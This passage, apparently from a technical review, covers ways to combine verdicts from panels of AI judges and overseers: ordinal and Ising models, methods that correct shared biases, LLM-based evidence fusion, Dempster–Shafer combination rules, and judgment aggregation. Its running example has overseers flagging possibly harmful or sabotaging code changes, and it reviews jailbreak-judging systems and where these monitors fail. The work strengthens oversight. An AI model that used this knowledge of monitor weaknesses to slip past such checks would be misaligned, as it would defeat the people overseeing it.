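Dawid–Skene treats the ratings 1 to 5 as five unrelated categories. It has to estimate how often each judge gives each rating at each true level of quality, which takes 20 separate numbers per judge. A few hundred items provide little data for so many estimates. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, reduces the count to five by using the order of the ratings. The probability that a judge rates an item k or higher is

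P(rating ≥ k) = σ(αθ − βₖ)

where θ is the item's quality and σ is the logistic function, which converts log-odds into a probability. The thresholds βₖ measure the judge's strictness, and α measures how well its ratings separate good items from bad ones. As in Dawid–Skene, the method alternates between estimating the quality of the items and estimating the properties of the judges. A judge's influence is roughly proportional to α², so one with an α of 2 counts about 16 times as much as one with an α of 0.5, other things being equal. Quality can have several dimensions, such as the coherence and relevance of a summary. The method estimates how these are correlated and uses ratings on one to improve the estimates on another.

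Ahn tested the method on summaries, dialogue replies and translations that people had already rated. He drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten models, and measured the rank correlation between the combined scores and the human ratings. With 50 summaries, the correlation was 0.545 for the method, 0.518 for the mean and 0.514 for Dawid–Skene. With all 1,600 summaries, the correlations were 0.568, 0.543 and 0.561 respectively. The method had the highest average correlation on all three benchmarks, but the gains were small. On the summaries, a mean that left out the highest and lowest ratings achieved at least 60% of the method's gain over the ordinary mean.

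This method still assumes that the judges are independent once an item's quality is fixed. It beat the mean in about 96% of panels that contained two related models, so some dependence doesn't eliminate its advantage. But dependence also weakens the mean, and Ahn notes that the method inherits any bias all the judges share.

### Modelling the dependence between judges

Balasubramanian and colleagues drop the independence assumption and estimate the dependence between each pair of judges. They use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms influence their neighbours. With each vote Jⱼ written as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the probability of a set of votes, given the true answer, is proportional to

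exp(sum of hⱼJⱼ over judges + sum of WⱼₖJⱼJₖ over pairs)

Here hⱼ reflects how readily judge j votes yes, and Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote yes together. Both values can differ depending on whether an item's true answer is yes or no.

An example with three invented judges and an even prior shows the danger of assuming independence. Judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike, while judge 2 usually differs from them. On one item, judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes. If the votes are treated as independent, their likelihood ratios of 8.5, 13.8 and 0.26 multiply to 30, which gives a 96.8% probability that the answer is yes. But judges 2 and 3 hardly ever both vote yes, and when they do, the answer is almost always no. This combination of three votes occurs for 0.48% of items whose answer is no and only 0.02% of items whose answer is yes, so the correct probability of yes is 3.8%.

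The example shows that a developer can know every judge's error rates exactly and still reach a confident wrong answer. But the case is extreme, because judges 1 and 3 are worse than chance (they vote yes more often when the answer is no than when it is yes) and this pattern of votes appears on only one item in 400. Over all eight possible patterns, assuming independence would lower accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points.

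If pairs of judges interact in the same way whatever the true answer is, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with the weights corrected for the dependence between judges. If the interaction changes with the true answer, whether judges agree is itself evidence about that answer, so the rule also needs terms for pairs of votes. For example, judges might split on harmless changes but nearly all vote the same way, rightly or wrongly, on harmful ones.

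Balasubramanian and colleagues tested both versions with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was accurate. The methods learned from between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items per task, with these accuracies:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising model, same dependence for both answers | Ising model, different dependence |
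|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Gains of seven or eight points over the weighted vote are large for a change in the combining rule alone. They also count against the strongest reading of Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated judges. But the model needs a lot of data because it has to estimate the dependence between every pair of judges, and the version that allows this dependence to vary estimates it twice per pair. Six judges form 15 pairs, and 32 judges would form 496. The model also leaves out dependence that appears only among three or more judges, and its theoretical guarantees assume that the developer already knows the right parameters.

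### How a shared bias can pass for quality

Even a perfect description of how judges' scores vary together may not be enough to tell which judges are right. For example, ten judges might score long answers to factual questions, with five responding only to correctness and five only to length. If correctness and length are unrelated across the answers and vary by similar amounts, the scores form two clusters. We can't tell from the scores which cluster tracks correctness, because the pattern would be the same if the two groups swapped roles.

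Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove a general version of this. They treat each judge's score as a mixture of quality and some irrelevant feature, and show that different mixtures can produce the same distribution of scores. The problem would remain even with unlimited data, so a method without labels needs some other assumption to identify quality. Dawid–Skene assumes that judges agree only because they are right, so if most of them favour long answers, it will give the most weight to the judges who favour length most consistently.

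*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker assumption by allowing for confounders, which are features other than quality that affect several judges' scores. It uses the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix to separate direct links between a few judges from hidden factors that affect many of them. It treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and the others as confounders, and weights the judges by how closely they follow the quality factor. A second version, for labels and preferences, finds three groups of judges that are independent of one another once the hidden factors are fixed, and uses patterns across all three groups.

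Zhao and colleagues tested these methods on 12 public benchmarks, with panels of 11 to 20 small models. On UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers, the average error fell from 0.851 with majority voting to 0.623, a reduction of 26.8%. But majority voting is a poor way to combine numerical scores. Compared with simple averaging, which had an error of 0.686, the reduction was 9%. On five of the six tasks with labels or preferences, one of the two versions was the most accurate method. But the choice of version mattered a great deal, and a developer without labels wouldn't know which to use. On one preference dataset, the first version was right 54.3% of the time, the second 69.5% and a majority vote 62.6%.

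The method also made scores less sensitive to emojis and extra formatting. When these were added to answers without changing the content, the combined score moved by 0.375 on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.506 for simple averaging. Still, if length affects the judges more than correctness does, the strongest shared factor will be length. When this seems likely, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor.

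Shin and Sala's own method, VoirDire, gets the missing information from an experiment. It copies some items, changing a feature such as length or formatting while ideally leaving the quality alone, and has the same judges score the originals and the copies. Because the quality should be the same, any consistent difference in the scores reveals a bias. The method reduces the part of the scores that responds to such changes, then chooses weights that make the combined score vary as much as possible between different items and as little as possible between an item and its copies. For code changes, a developer might reformat the code or rewrite the comments and have the overseers assess it again.

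Shin and Sala compared VoirDire with CARE and several other methods on 12 datasets, using 32 pairs of originals and copies for each type of rewrite. VoirDire reduced the average error on scoring tasks by 7.4% and raised accuracy on the other tasks by 2.2 percentage points, compared with the best alternative on each dataset. Its largest gains were 5.3 points on RewardBench 2, a test of preferences between answers, and a 26.8% reduction in error on Yelp reviews. (CARE's best figure is the same by coincidence, since the datasets and baselines differ.) VoirDire was slightly less accurate than CARE on one dataset of toxic comments.

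VoirDire can target only the features that someone thinks to vary, and a rewrite may accidentally change the quality. The first limitation is less serious because the corrections carried over to related biases. When Shin and Sala calibrated the method on other kinds of formatting, such as numbered sections, it kept 72% to 81% of its protection against the original decorative rewrites, and almost all of its protection against fake citations.

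The rewrites need no labels, but Shin and Sala used labelled items to choose the types of rewrite and set two parameters. A developer who has such labels should also check how well the best single judge does, because relying on that judge alone often worked best in Berti-Equille's tests.

### Letting a language model combine the evidence

Instead of applying a formula, a developer might give all the verdicts to another language model and ask for an overall probability. That model then has to detect when several verdicts repeat the same evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this on 2,976 artificial problems whose right answers they could calculate exactly. Each problem had a hidden yes/no fact and two sources that each produced three reports. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the correlation between reports from the same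 source varied from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The prompt included all of these parameters.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability on all but one or two problems. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to repeated reports, and GPT-6 Luna tended to stay close to the prior probability. When a source's three reports were identical, Haiku counted them as 2.91 independent reports. A single report should raise an even prior to 0.65, but a weight of 2.91 reports would raise it to 0.86.

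Shao and colleagues also tested a common remedy, an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. For Haiku, they found:

| Correlation between reports from one source | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Haiku's weight without the instruction | Effect of the instruction on Haiku's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | +0.030 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | +0.007 |
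| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | −0.010 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | −0.030 |

The instruction helps when the reports are near copies and hurts when they contain separate evidence. Opus and Sol followed it exactly, and their squared error on independent reports rose from almost zero to 0.044. Luna rarely followed it, yet its answers on independent reports improved. A developer should therefore compare the model's accuracy with and without the instruction on labelled cases, because whether the model follows it doesn't show whether it helps.

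A gentler note did much less harm, raising a model's squared error by 0.0002 in the worst case. It told the models that copies add no information, but that different reports from one source may add some, depending on how the source produces them.

Developers rarely know the correlation between their overseers as precisely as these prompts stated it. In a further test on 998 of the problems, Shao and colleagues withheld some of the parameters and described the dependence only in words. Opus's answers were within 0.001 of the probability calculated from the full information on 319 problems, and Sol's on 435. When the prompt gave the numbers, both models were that close on all 998. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since the models no longer had enough information to calculate the exact answer.

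## Combining belief functions when sources conflict

Bayes' rule requires a record of each overseer's past reports, which developers often lack. Sometimes the overseer itself has too little information to judge. A single probability can't show this, because an overseer may report 0.5 whether it found strong evidence on both sides or couldn't open the file. Belief functions, which the statistician Arthur Dempster introduced in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed into a general theory in 1976, let a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. They also measure how far the sources contradict each other. The many rules for handling that contradiction give very different answers for a split panel.

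### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts from a list of answers, exactly one of which is right. A mass function divides a total belief of 1 among sets of these answers. For a code change, the sets are "harmful", "harmless" and the set of both, which means "unknown". Mass on "unknown" is belief that the evidence doesn't settle whether the change is harmful.

Two totals summarise how a mass function m bears on a set of answers X. Dezert and Smarandache, in *DSmT*, define them as follows:

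- belief in X = the sum of m(Y) over all sets Y that lie inside X
- plausibility of X = the sum of m(Y) over all sets Y that overlap X

Belief in harm counts only the mass that points specifically to harm. Plausibility adds the mass that is compatible with harm, so it equals 1 minus the belief that the change is harmless. The gap between the two separates balanced evidence from missing evidence:

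| What the overseer has | Harmful | Harmless | Unknown | Belief in harm | Plausibility of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong evidence on both sides | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weak evidence on both sides | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| No evidence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the running example, suppose that A and B each put a mass of 0.9 on "harmful", C puts 0.9 on "harmless", and each leaves 0.1 on "unknown". This is a new modelling choice that does not follow from the probabilities of harm that A, B and C gave, which were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. A's probability of 0.9 implies a 0.1 probability that the change is harmless, whereas the masses assume A has no evidence that it is harmless. The choice matters most for C, because a mass of 0.9 on "harmless" means that C found strong evidence of safety, while its probability of 0.1 could have meant that it found nothing either way.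 In that case, all of C's mass would belong on "unknown", and C would have no effect on the result.

An overseer's masses are hard to check. A developer can compare a stated probability with the share of changes that turn out to be harmful. But no change turns out to be "unknown", so there is no observed share to compare with the uncommitted mass. Developers often just pick a number for it.

### Where the conflict goes

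To combine two mass functions, we pair every set in one with every set in the other, multiply their masses and give the product to the answers that the two sets have in common. A and B never contradict each other, so together they put 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 on "harmful" and 0.01 on "unknown". Adding C gives:

| | C: harmless, 0.9 | C: unknown, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A and B: harmful, 0.99** | contradiction, 0.891 | harmful, 0.099 |
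| **A and B: unknown, 0.01** | harmless, 0.009 | unknown, 0.001 |

The 0.891 is the conflict mass. It belongs to no answer because no change is both harmful and harmless. The combination rules differ mainly in where they assign this mass.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict mass, K, and divides the remaining masses by 1 − K so that they sum to 1. Here the divisor is 0.109, which gives 0.908 for "harmful", 0.083 for "harmless" and 0.009 for "unknown". This looks like strong support for "harmful", but it is based on the 11% of the mass that was not in conflict.

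Ronald Yager's rule moves the conflict mass to "unknown". The panel then has 0.099 on "harmful", 0.009 on "harmless" and 0.892 on "unknown". Didier Dubois and Henri Prade instead proposed moving the mass from a contradiction between two answers to the set containing just those two. When there are only two possible answers, that set is "unknown", so their rule differs from Yager's only when there are three or more.

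Philippe Smets leaves the conflict mass on the empty set and treats it as a sign that the right answer may not be on the list. This "open-world" reading makes sense if the list contains types of security flaw, since the change might have a flaw of some other type. It is less natural for a yes/no question, although a large conflict mass could still be a sign that A and C are judging different things. To make a decision, Smets rescales the remaining mass as Dempster does, so the decision is the same.

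Martin and Osswald (2008), in *Toward a combination rule to deal with partial conflict and specificity*, say that all of these rules except Dubois and Prade's assume that every source is reliable. For panels that may have unreliable members, they describe a "disjunctive" rule, which assigns each product to the union of the two sets instead of their intersection. For A, B and C, this rule puts everything on "unknown", because each answer is compatible with at least one overseer in every combination. The result is safe but useless for choosing between the answers.

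Discounting is a less drastic way to allow for unreliable sources. If an overseer has reliability α, the developer multiplies its committed masses by α and moves the rest to "unknown" before combining. At 70% reliability, each overseer's 0.9 becomes 0.63, and its uncommitted mass rises to 0.37. Dempster's rule then gives 0.700 for "harmful", 0.189 for "harmless" and 0.111 for "unknown". At 50% reliability, the figures are 0.559, 0.198 and 0.242.

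A reliability of 70% means that the overseer's report has a 70% chance of being informative and otherwise provides no evidence. This is different from how often the overseer is right. An overseer that tosses a coin is right half the time, but its reliability is zero. If uninformative verdicts are right half the time, an overseer with a reliability of 70% gives the right verdict 85% of the time.

In 2000, Catherine Murphy suggested averaging the mass functions before combining them. The panel's average is 0.6 on "harmful", 0.3 on "harmless" and 0.1 on "unknown". Her method then uses Dempster's rule to combine three copies of this average, one for each source, which gives 0.842 for "harmful". Averaging stops any one source from ruling out an answer that the others support, and combining the copies strengthens belief in an answer that the sources agree on.

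| Rule | Harmful | Harmless | Unknown | Probability of harm, splitting "unknown" evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.908 | 0.083 | 0.009 | 0.91 |
| Yager | 0.099 | 0.009 | 0.892 | 0.55 |
| Murphy | 0.842 | 0.155 | 0.002 | 0.84 |
| Dempster, after discounting to 70% | 0.700 | 0.189 | 0.111 | 0.76 |

The last column shows the pignistic probability, Smets's term for the result of splitting the mass on each set equally among its answers. Martin and Osswald describe it as a compromise, because decisions based on belief are pessimistic and those based on plausibility are often too optimistic. With the costs in the running example, a review is best when the probability of harm is between 0.03 and 0.70, so Yager's rule leads to a review and the other three lead to blocking the change. An even split ignores the base rate, but dividing the unknown mass 10 to 90 instead would not change any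 of these decisions.

A developer can also use the range from belief to plausibility directly. Under Yager's rule, the probability of harm is between 0.099 and 0.991. Allowing the change would have an expected cost of at least 9.9, so a review at 3 is clearly better. But the expected cost of blocking it is between 0.1 and 9, so the masses aren't enough to choose between blocking and review. After discounting, the range narrows to 0.70 to 0.81, and blocking is about as good as a review at the bottom of the range and better everywhere else.

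### Sharing the conflict between the parties

Dezert and Smarandache prefer to return each piece of conflict to the answers that caused it. In their rule, PCR5 (short for "proportional conflict redistribution"), each answer gets a share in proportion to the mass that its source gave it. For two sources,

m(X) = m₁₂(X) + Σ [ m₁(X)² m₂(Y) / (m₁(X) + m₂(Y)) + m₂(X)² m₁(Y) / (m₂(X) + m₁(Y)) ]

where m₁₂(X) is the mass from multiplying without rescaling, and the sum covers every set Y that has no answer in common with X.

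For A and C alone, multiplication gives 0.09 to each answer, 0.01 to "unknown" and 0.81 to conflict. Each source puts 0.9 on its answer, so PCR5 splits the conflict equally, leaving 0.495 on each answer and 0.01 on "unknown". Yager's rule would leave 0.82 on "unknown". PCR5 thus makes a strong disagreement look like balanced evidence, which loses the distinction that mass functions are meant to preserve.

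In an example with unequal masses, one source puts 0.6 on the first answer, the other puts 0.3 on the second, and each leaves the rest unknown. The conflict is 0.18, and PCR5 returns 0.12 of it to the first answer and 0.06 to the second. The final masses are 0.54 for the first answer, 0.18 for the second and 0.28 for unknown. Dempster's rule gives about 0.51, 0.15 and 0.34. Dezert and Smarandache object that this increases the unknown mass even though it was not part of the conflict.

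The proportional rule can be extended to larger panels in more than one way. PCR5 multiplies the masses of sources that agree, so when A, B and C all commit, the weight for "harmful" is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, against 0.9 for "harmless". The two agreeing overseers together then get a smaller share of that conflict than the lone dissenter. PCR6, which Martin and Osswald use, counts each source's mass separately, so "harmful" gets two thirds. The final mass on "harmful" is about 0.53 under PCR5 and 0.66 under PCR6.

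### Zadeh's example

Lotfi Zadeh published the most famous objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. In his example, two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. One puts 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a tumour, and the other puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a tumour. Their diagnoses agree only when both are a tumour, which has a combined mass of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 and rescales, which gives a tumour a mass of 1, meaning certainty, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

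The same thing could happen with code changes. Suppose one overseer puts 0.99 on sabotage and 0.01 on "harmless", and another puts 0.99 on an honest mistake and 0.01 on "harmless". Both are almost sure that the change will do damage, yet Dempster's rule makes it certainly harmless. If the developer merges the two kinds of harm before combining, the same rule gives "harmful" 0.9999. The other rules do better without merging:

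| Rule | Belief in harm of either kind | Plausibility of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 |
| Yager | 0 | 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.9801 | 0.9999 |
| PCR5 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 |

Dubois and Prade's rule does well here because it moves the mass from the main contradiction to "sabotage or mistake", which the two overseers agree on.

Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that the inputs are at fault. A mass function that gives concussion no plausibility rules it out absolutely. If the first doctor has really ruled out concussion and the second has really ruled out meningitis, a tumour is the only possibility left. According to Dezert and Smarandache, Rolf Haenni made this argument at a conference in 2005. He also suggested that a patient might have two of the conditions at once, and proposed discounting the reports of doctors who contradict each other so badly, by 20% in his example.

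Dezert and Smarandache answer that a doctor who gives a diagnosis zero is expressing a personal judgment, which doesn't prove the diagnosis impossible. They also find it absurd that the rule gives the same certainty whatever positive mass the doctors put on a tumour. They respond to the suggestion that a patient could have two conditions at once with an example where the answers can't overlap, the remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when a number is divided by three. They also ask why the discount should be 20% and not 15% or 22%.

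The defence is right about the mathematics, since Bayes' rule and the logarithmic pool also eliminate any answer that one source gives a zero. But the critics are right that overseers often report unjustified zeros. Small changes to the inputs remove the paradox. If each doctor moves just 0.001 from the favoured diagnosis to the one previously ruled out, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 0.476 each and a tumour 0.048. The size of the discount hardly matters here either, since discounts of 15%, 20% and 22% all give meningitis and concussion between 0.43 and 0.46 each. A developer who uses Dempster's rule should therefore never enter an unjustified zero, and can avoid doing so by leaving some mass on "unknown".

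Dezert and Smarandache also object to discounting sources merely because they conflict. In their example, one professor rates a student very good and another rates the same student very bad, but both can be fully reliable because one teaches mathematics and the other English. This is a good reason not to treat conflict as proof of unreliability, but it doesn't favour any particular combination rule, because the professors, like the Thai bar examiners, are answering different questions.

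### Independence and order

Dempster's rule assumes that the sources are independent. If B copies A, the developer should combine only A and C, which gives "harmful" and "harmless" 0.474 each. Counting B as a separate source raises "harmful" to 0.908. Combining A with itself raises its 0.9 for "harmful" to 0.99. Most other rules have the same problem, though Martin and Osswald mention an exception designed for highly dependent experts. Murphy's averaging doesn't help, because it still combines as many copies of the average as there are sources.

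Dezert and Smarandache call two sources independent if knowing one's report leaves us totally ignorant of what the other will report. Taken literally, this definition would exclude any two competent overseers, because both tend to flag harmful changes. Conditional independence, which Bayes' rule also uses, is a more practical requirement for a panel.

Dempster's rule gives the same result in whatever order the reports arrive, a property called associativity. Many of its rivals lose this property. If the developer applies Yager's rule to A and B and then adds C, "harmful" gets 0.099. If A and C come first, their conflict goes to "unknown", and B's later report then claims most of that mass:

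| Order | Harmful | Harmless | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, then C | 0.099 | 0.009 | 0.892 |
| A and C, then B | 0.828 | 0.009 | 0.163 |

The same three reports thus support a finding of harm weakly or strongly depending on which overseer finishes last. Dezert and Smarandache describe a simple way to fix this by storing the multiplied masses with the conflict still separate, combining new reports with them, and redistributing the conflict only when someone needs an answer.

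Dempster's rule has a different weakness when reports arrive one at a time. In another of their examples, the first two sources have only one answer in common, so the rule gives it all the mass. A third source then gives that answer no mass, and the rule requires dividing zero by zero. Smets's version avoids the division but puts all the mass on the empty set, where it stays whatever later sources report. Software that uses either rule needs a way to handle total conflict.

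### Agreement with probability theory

When each source puts all its mass on single answers, its mass function is an ordinary probability distribution. Dempster's rule then gives the same result as multiplying the odds, so it matches Bayes' rule only when the reports are independent and the prior is even.

Dempster's rule can also treat the base rate as a separate source, with a mass of 0.1 on "harmful" and 0.9 on "harmless". *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for single answers, which multiplies the sources' plausibilities and divides by 1 − K. A's mass function gives "harmful" a plausibility of 1 and "harmless" a plausibility of 0.1, so it acts like a likelihood ratio of 10. B's does the same, and C's acts like a ratio of 1/10. The product of the three ratios is 10, and multiplying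 it by the prior odds of 1/9 gives odds of 10/9, or a probability of harm of 0.53.

Adding the base rate lowers the result from 0.91 to 0.53 and changes the decision from blocking to review. It also leaves no belief assigned to "unknown", because the base rate is a complete probability distribution. The calculation is then Bayes' rule with a particular way of choosing the likelihood ratios. Belief functions offer something different only when the developer has no base rate or doesn't trust it.

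Critics have also questioned whether strongly conflicting sources should be combined at all. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, an abstract from the 1980s, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) describe the validity of rescaling as controversial, especially for probability distributions. They imagine a table with one row per individual and one column per source, each cell listing the answers that source considers possible for that individual. Two sources can be combined only if there is a table that fits both mass functions and in which the two cells in every row share an answer.

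A and C fail this test. In a table of ten changes, A's column would have "harmful" in nine rows and C's would have "harmless" in nine, so at least eight rows would contain a contradiction. The test is very strict, because any two different probability distributions fail it, even those of two overseers that gave probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. Few developers could accept it as a general rule, but it does show how little A and C agree, although Dempster's rule combines their verdicts into 0.908.

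Smets would not regard disagreement with Bayes' rule as an error, because he treats belief functions as a theory of belief that needs no underlying probabilities. The practical test for a panel of overseers is how well the combined result predicts which changes are harmful, and a developer can measure that on labelled cases whether or not Smets is right.

### Uses with AI judges

*JAILJUDGE* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses Dempster's rule to combine scores from judges of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. Three copies of GPT-4 each score a response from 1 (safe) to 10 (a complete jailbreak). The system divides each score by 10 to get p, then assigns a mass of 0.9p to "jailbroken", 0.9(1 − p) to "not jailbroken" and 0.1 to "uncertain". It combines the three mass functions and multiplies the resulting mass on "jailbroken" by 10 to get a new score.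 In the full system, three more copies of GPT-4 vote on whether to accept this result, and a seventh makes the final decision.

The fixed 0.1 avoids most of the trouble with zeros, but it stays the same whether or not a judge understood the response. The conversion also treats a score of 5 as neutral, whereas the paper counts any score above 2 as a jailbreak. If all three judges give a 3, each score counts as a jailbreak, but the combined score is 1.1, below the cut-off. The judges are also far from independent, because they are three copies of one model with the same prompt.

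*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) tested the same methods with two open-weight models, as baselines for its own system, in which two agents debate whether a response breaks a written policy. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of jailbreaks or other harmful responses that the method catches). A perfect score is 1.

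| Test | Model | One judge | Three judges, Dempster's rule | Full JAILJUDGE system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: main test set | GPT-4 | 0.809 | 0.832 | 0.913 |
| Liu and colleagues: ten languages | GPT-4 | 0.563 | 0.643 | 0.679 |
| Liu and colleagues: JBB Behaviors | GPT-4 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Liu and colleagues: WildTest | GPT-4 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.676 |
| Suleymanov and colleagues: average of eight datasets | Llama-3-70B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
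| Suleymanov and colleagues: average of eight datasets | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Suleymanov and colleagues: nine types of attack | Llama-3-70B | 0.722 | 0.709 | 0.847 |
| Suleymanov and colleagues: nine types of attack | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.751 | 0.749 | 0.901 |

With GPT-4, three combined judges did somewhat better than one. The gain on WildTest is doubtful, because the single judge's published precision and recall imply an F1 score of 0.644, not 0.611. On the test in ten languages, precision rose from 0.47 to 0.67 while recall fell from 0.70 to 0.62. This would happen if the rule pushes middling scores below the cut-off, so a stricter cut-off for one judge might have achieved part of the gain. With the open-weight models, three combined judges did about as well as one.

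The full system did much better on the nine types of attack. The extra agents must account for that, since combining the judges' scores didn't help there. The voting agents may have helped because their prompt lists explicit safety rules, which the judges' prompt lacks. The debate system, which also relies on written rules, scored up to 0.904 on the same attacks and averaged up to 0.86 on the eight datasets.

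Neither study reports a comparison between Dempster's rule and other ways of combining the same three scores, such as averaging them or taking a majority vote. There is therefore no evidence from these systems that the rule beats a simple average. The comparison would take little effort because it needs no new verdicts.

Other researchers apply belief functions to signals from inside a single model. *EviRank* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far to trust each position in a ranking that a language model produces, such as a list of recommended films. It combines three signals, based on the model's internal representations, its attention to the input and its output probabilities. Its variant of Dempster's rule discounts each signal according to how much mass it leaves uncommitted. The method requires no record of past errors, but it gives the most weight to the most confident signal,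 even if that signal is wrong.

Huang and colleagues use conflict to detect errors in models that answer questions about images and sometimes describe things that aren't there. Their method treats the features in a model's upper layers as separate evidence about the next word, combines them with Dempster's rule and measures how much they conflict. High conflict suggests that the answer is wrong. They compared this measure with five other uncertainty measures on three models, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. Their measure improved the AUROC by an average of 4%, 10% and 7% on the three models.

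This result concerns features within one model, so it doesn't show that conflict between overseers predicts errors equally well. But it suggests that developers should record the conflict mass even if their rule discards it, perhaps to help choose items for review. The conflict mass isn't a pure measure of disagreement, though. Two overseers that both put 0.6 on "harmful", 0.3 on "harmless" and 0.1 on "unknown" agree completely, yet their conflict mass is 0.36, because each report splits its belief between "harmful" and "harmless". Martin and Osswald call a report's conflict with itself auto-conflict. Comparing the conflict between two reports with the auto-conflict of each helps to separate real disagreement from shared indecision.

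## Combining verdicts on several linked criteria

So far, each overseer has judged a single claim. Developers often want verdicts on several criteria, with an overall verdict that follows from them. Suppose a chatbot's answer is acceptable only if it is accurate and company policy permits it. A, B and C now judge one such answer:

| | Accurate? | Permitted? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
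| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majority verdicts on linked questions can contradict each other even when each judge is consistent. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in 1986. In their best-known example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority of judges can accept each condition while a different majority finds the defendant not liable. Philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

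With more criteria, even a unanimous verdict can contradict the majority's view on every criterion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three workers voting on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable, but each rejects a different one of these claims. All three therefore oppose the plan, although two of the three accept each claim. Similarly, three judges might all reject an answer, each for a fault that the other two do not find.

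The contradiction arises because the panel has to answer yes or no. A linear pool, which averages the verdicts, avoids it, because probabilities of 2/3 for "accurate", 2/3 for "permitted" and 1/3 for both are coherent. But the developer still has to decide whether to send the answer or withhold it.

### Why no rule meets every condition

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Their theorem applies to any panel of two or more judges that assesses two separate criteria and whether both hold. They ask for a rule that meets these conditions:

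- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any combination of verdicts, as long as each judge's own verdicts are complete and logically consistent.
- **Anonymity:** the result doesn't depend on which judge gave which verdicts.
- **Systematicity:** the panel's verdict on a claim depends only on the judges' verdicts on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
- **Rational results:** the panel answers every question, never accepts both a claim and its negation, and accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted.

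No rule meets all these conditions, as the example shows. "Accurate", "permitted" and "not acceptable" each have two votes out of three. Under anonymity only the number of votes matters, and under systematicity the same number must have the same effect on every claim. The panel must therefore accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because an answer that is accurate and permitted is acceptable. If it accepts none, it has rejected "not acceptable" and must accept "acceptable" in order to answer every question. This is also inconsistent, because an acceptable answer must be accurate and the panel has not accepted "accurate".

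The same clash occurs in larger odd-sized panels if the extra judges come in pairs, with one saying yes to everything and the other saying no to everything. If an even-sized panel splits equally over whether the answer is acceptable, the rule must accept both verdicts or neither.

Weakening the conditions helps little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem by Dietrich and List that drops anonymity and lets the rule treat different claims differently. The verdict on each claim must still depend only on the votes on that claim, and the panel must still adopt any verdict that all the judges share. The only rule that meets the remaining conditions is to copy the same judge every time.

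### Ways out

A developer therefore has to give something up:

| Way out | Result in the example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the criteria and derive the conclusion | Acceptable | The majority's view of the conclusion |
| Vote on the conclusion only | Not acceptable | Any verdict on the criteria |
| Fix an order of priority | Depends on the order | Equal treatment of the questions |
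| Choose the nearest consistent set of verdicts | A three-way tie | Separate decisions on each question |
| Require more than two thirds of the votes | No verdict on anything | An answer to every question |
| Leave the questions open when majorities clash | No verdict, so a reviewer decides | An answer to every question |
| Let one judge settle clashes | That judge's verdict | Equal treatment of the judges |

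Voting on the criteria is the natural choice when the rubric defines what "acceptable" means. But the result can depend on how finely the rubric divides the criteria, as Bovens and Rabinowicz (2004) point out in *Democracy and Argument*. Suppose policy permits an answer about an account if the user owns the account or an administrator has approved the request. One judge sees proof of ownership, another sees an approval, and the third sees neither. Two of the three therefore think policy permits the answer. But if they vote separately on ownership and approval, both claims fail by two votes to one, and the panel concludes policy forbids it.

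Voting only on the conclusion always leaves the panel's view incomplete, because the panel reaches no verdict on the individual criteria. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) suggests that this method may be enough in law but is unacceptable in general. It may be enough when an AI panel only has to block an answer, but it doesn't identify what to fix.

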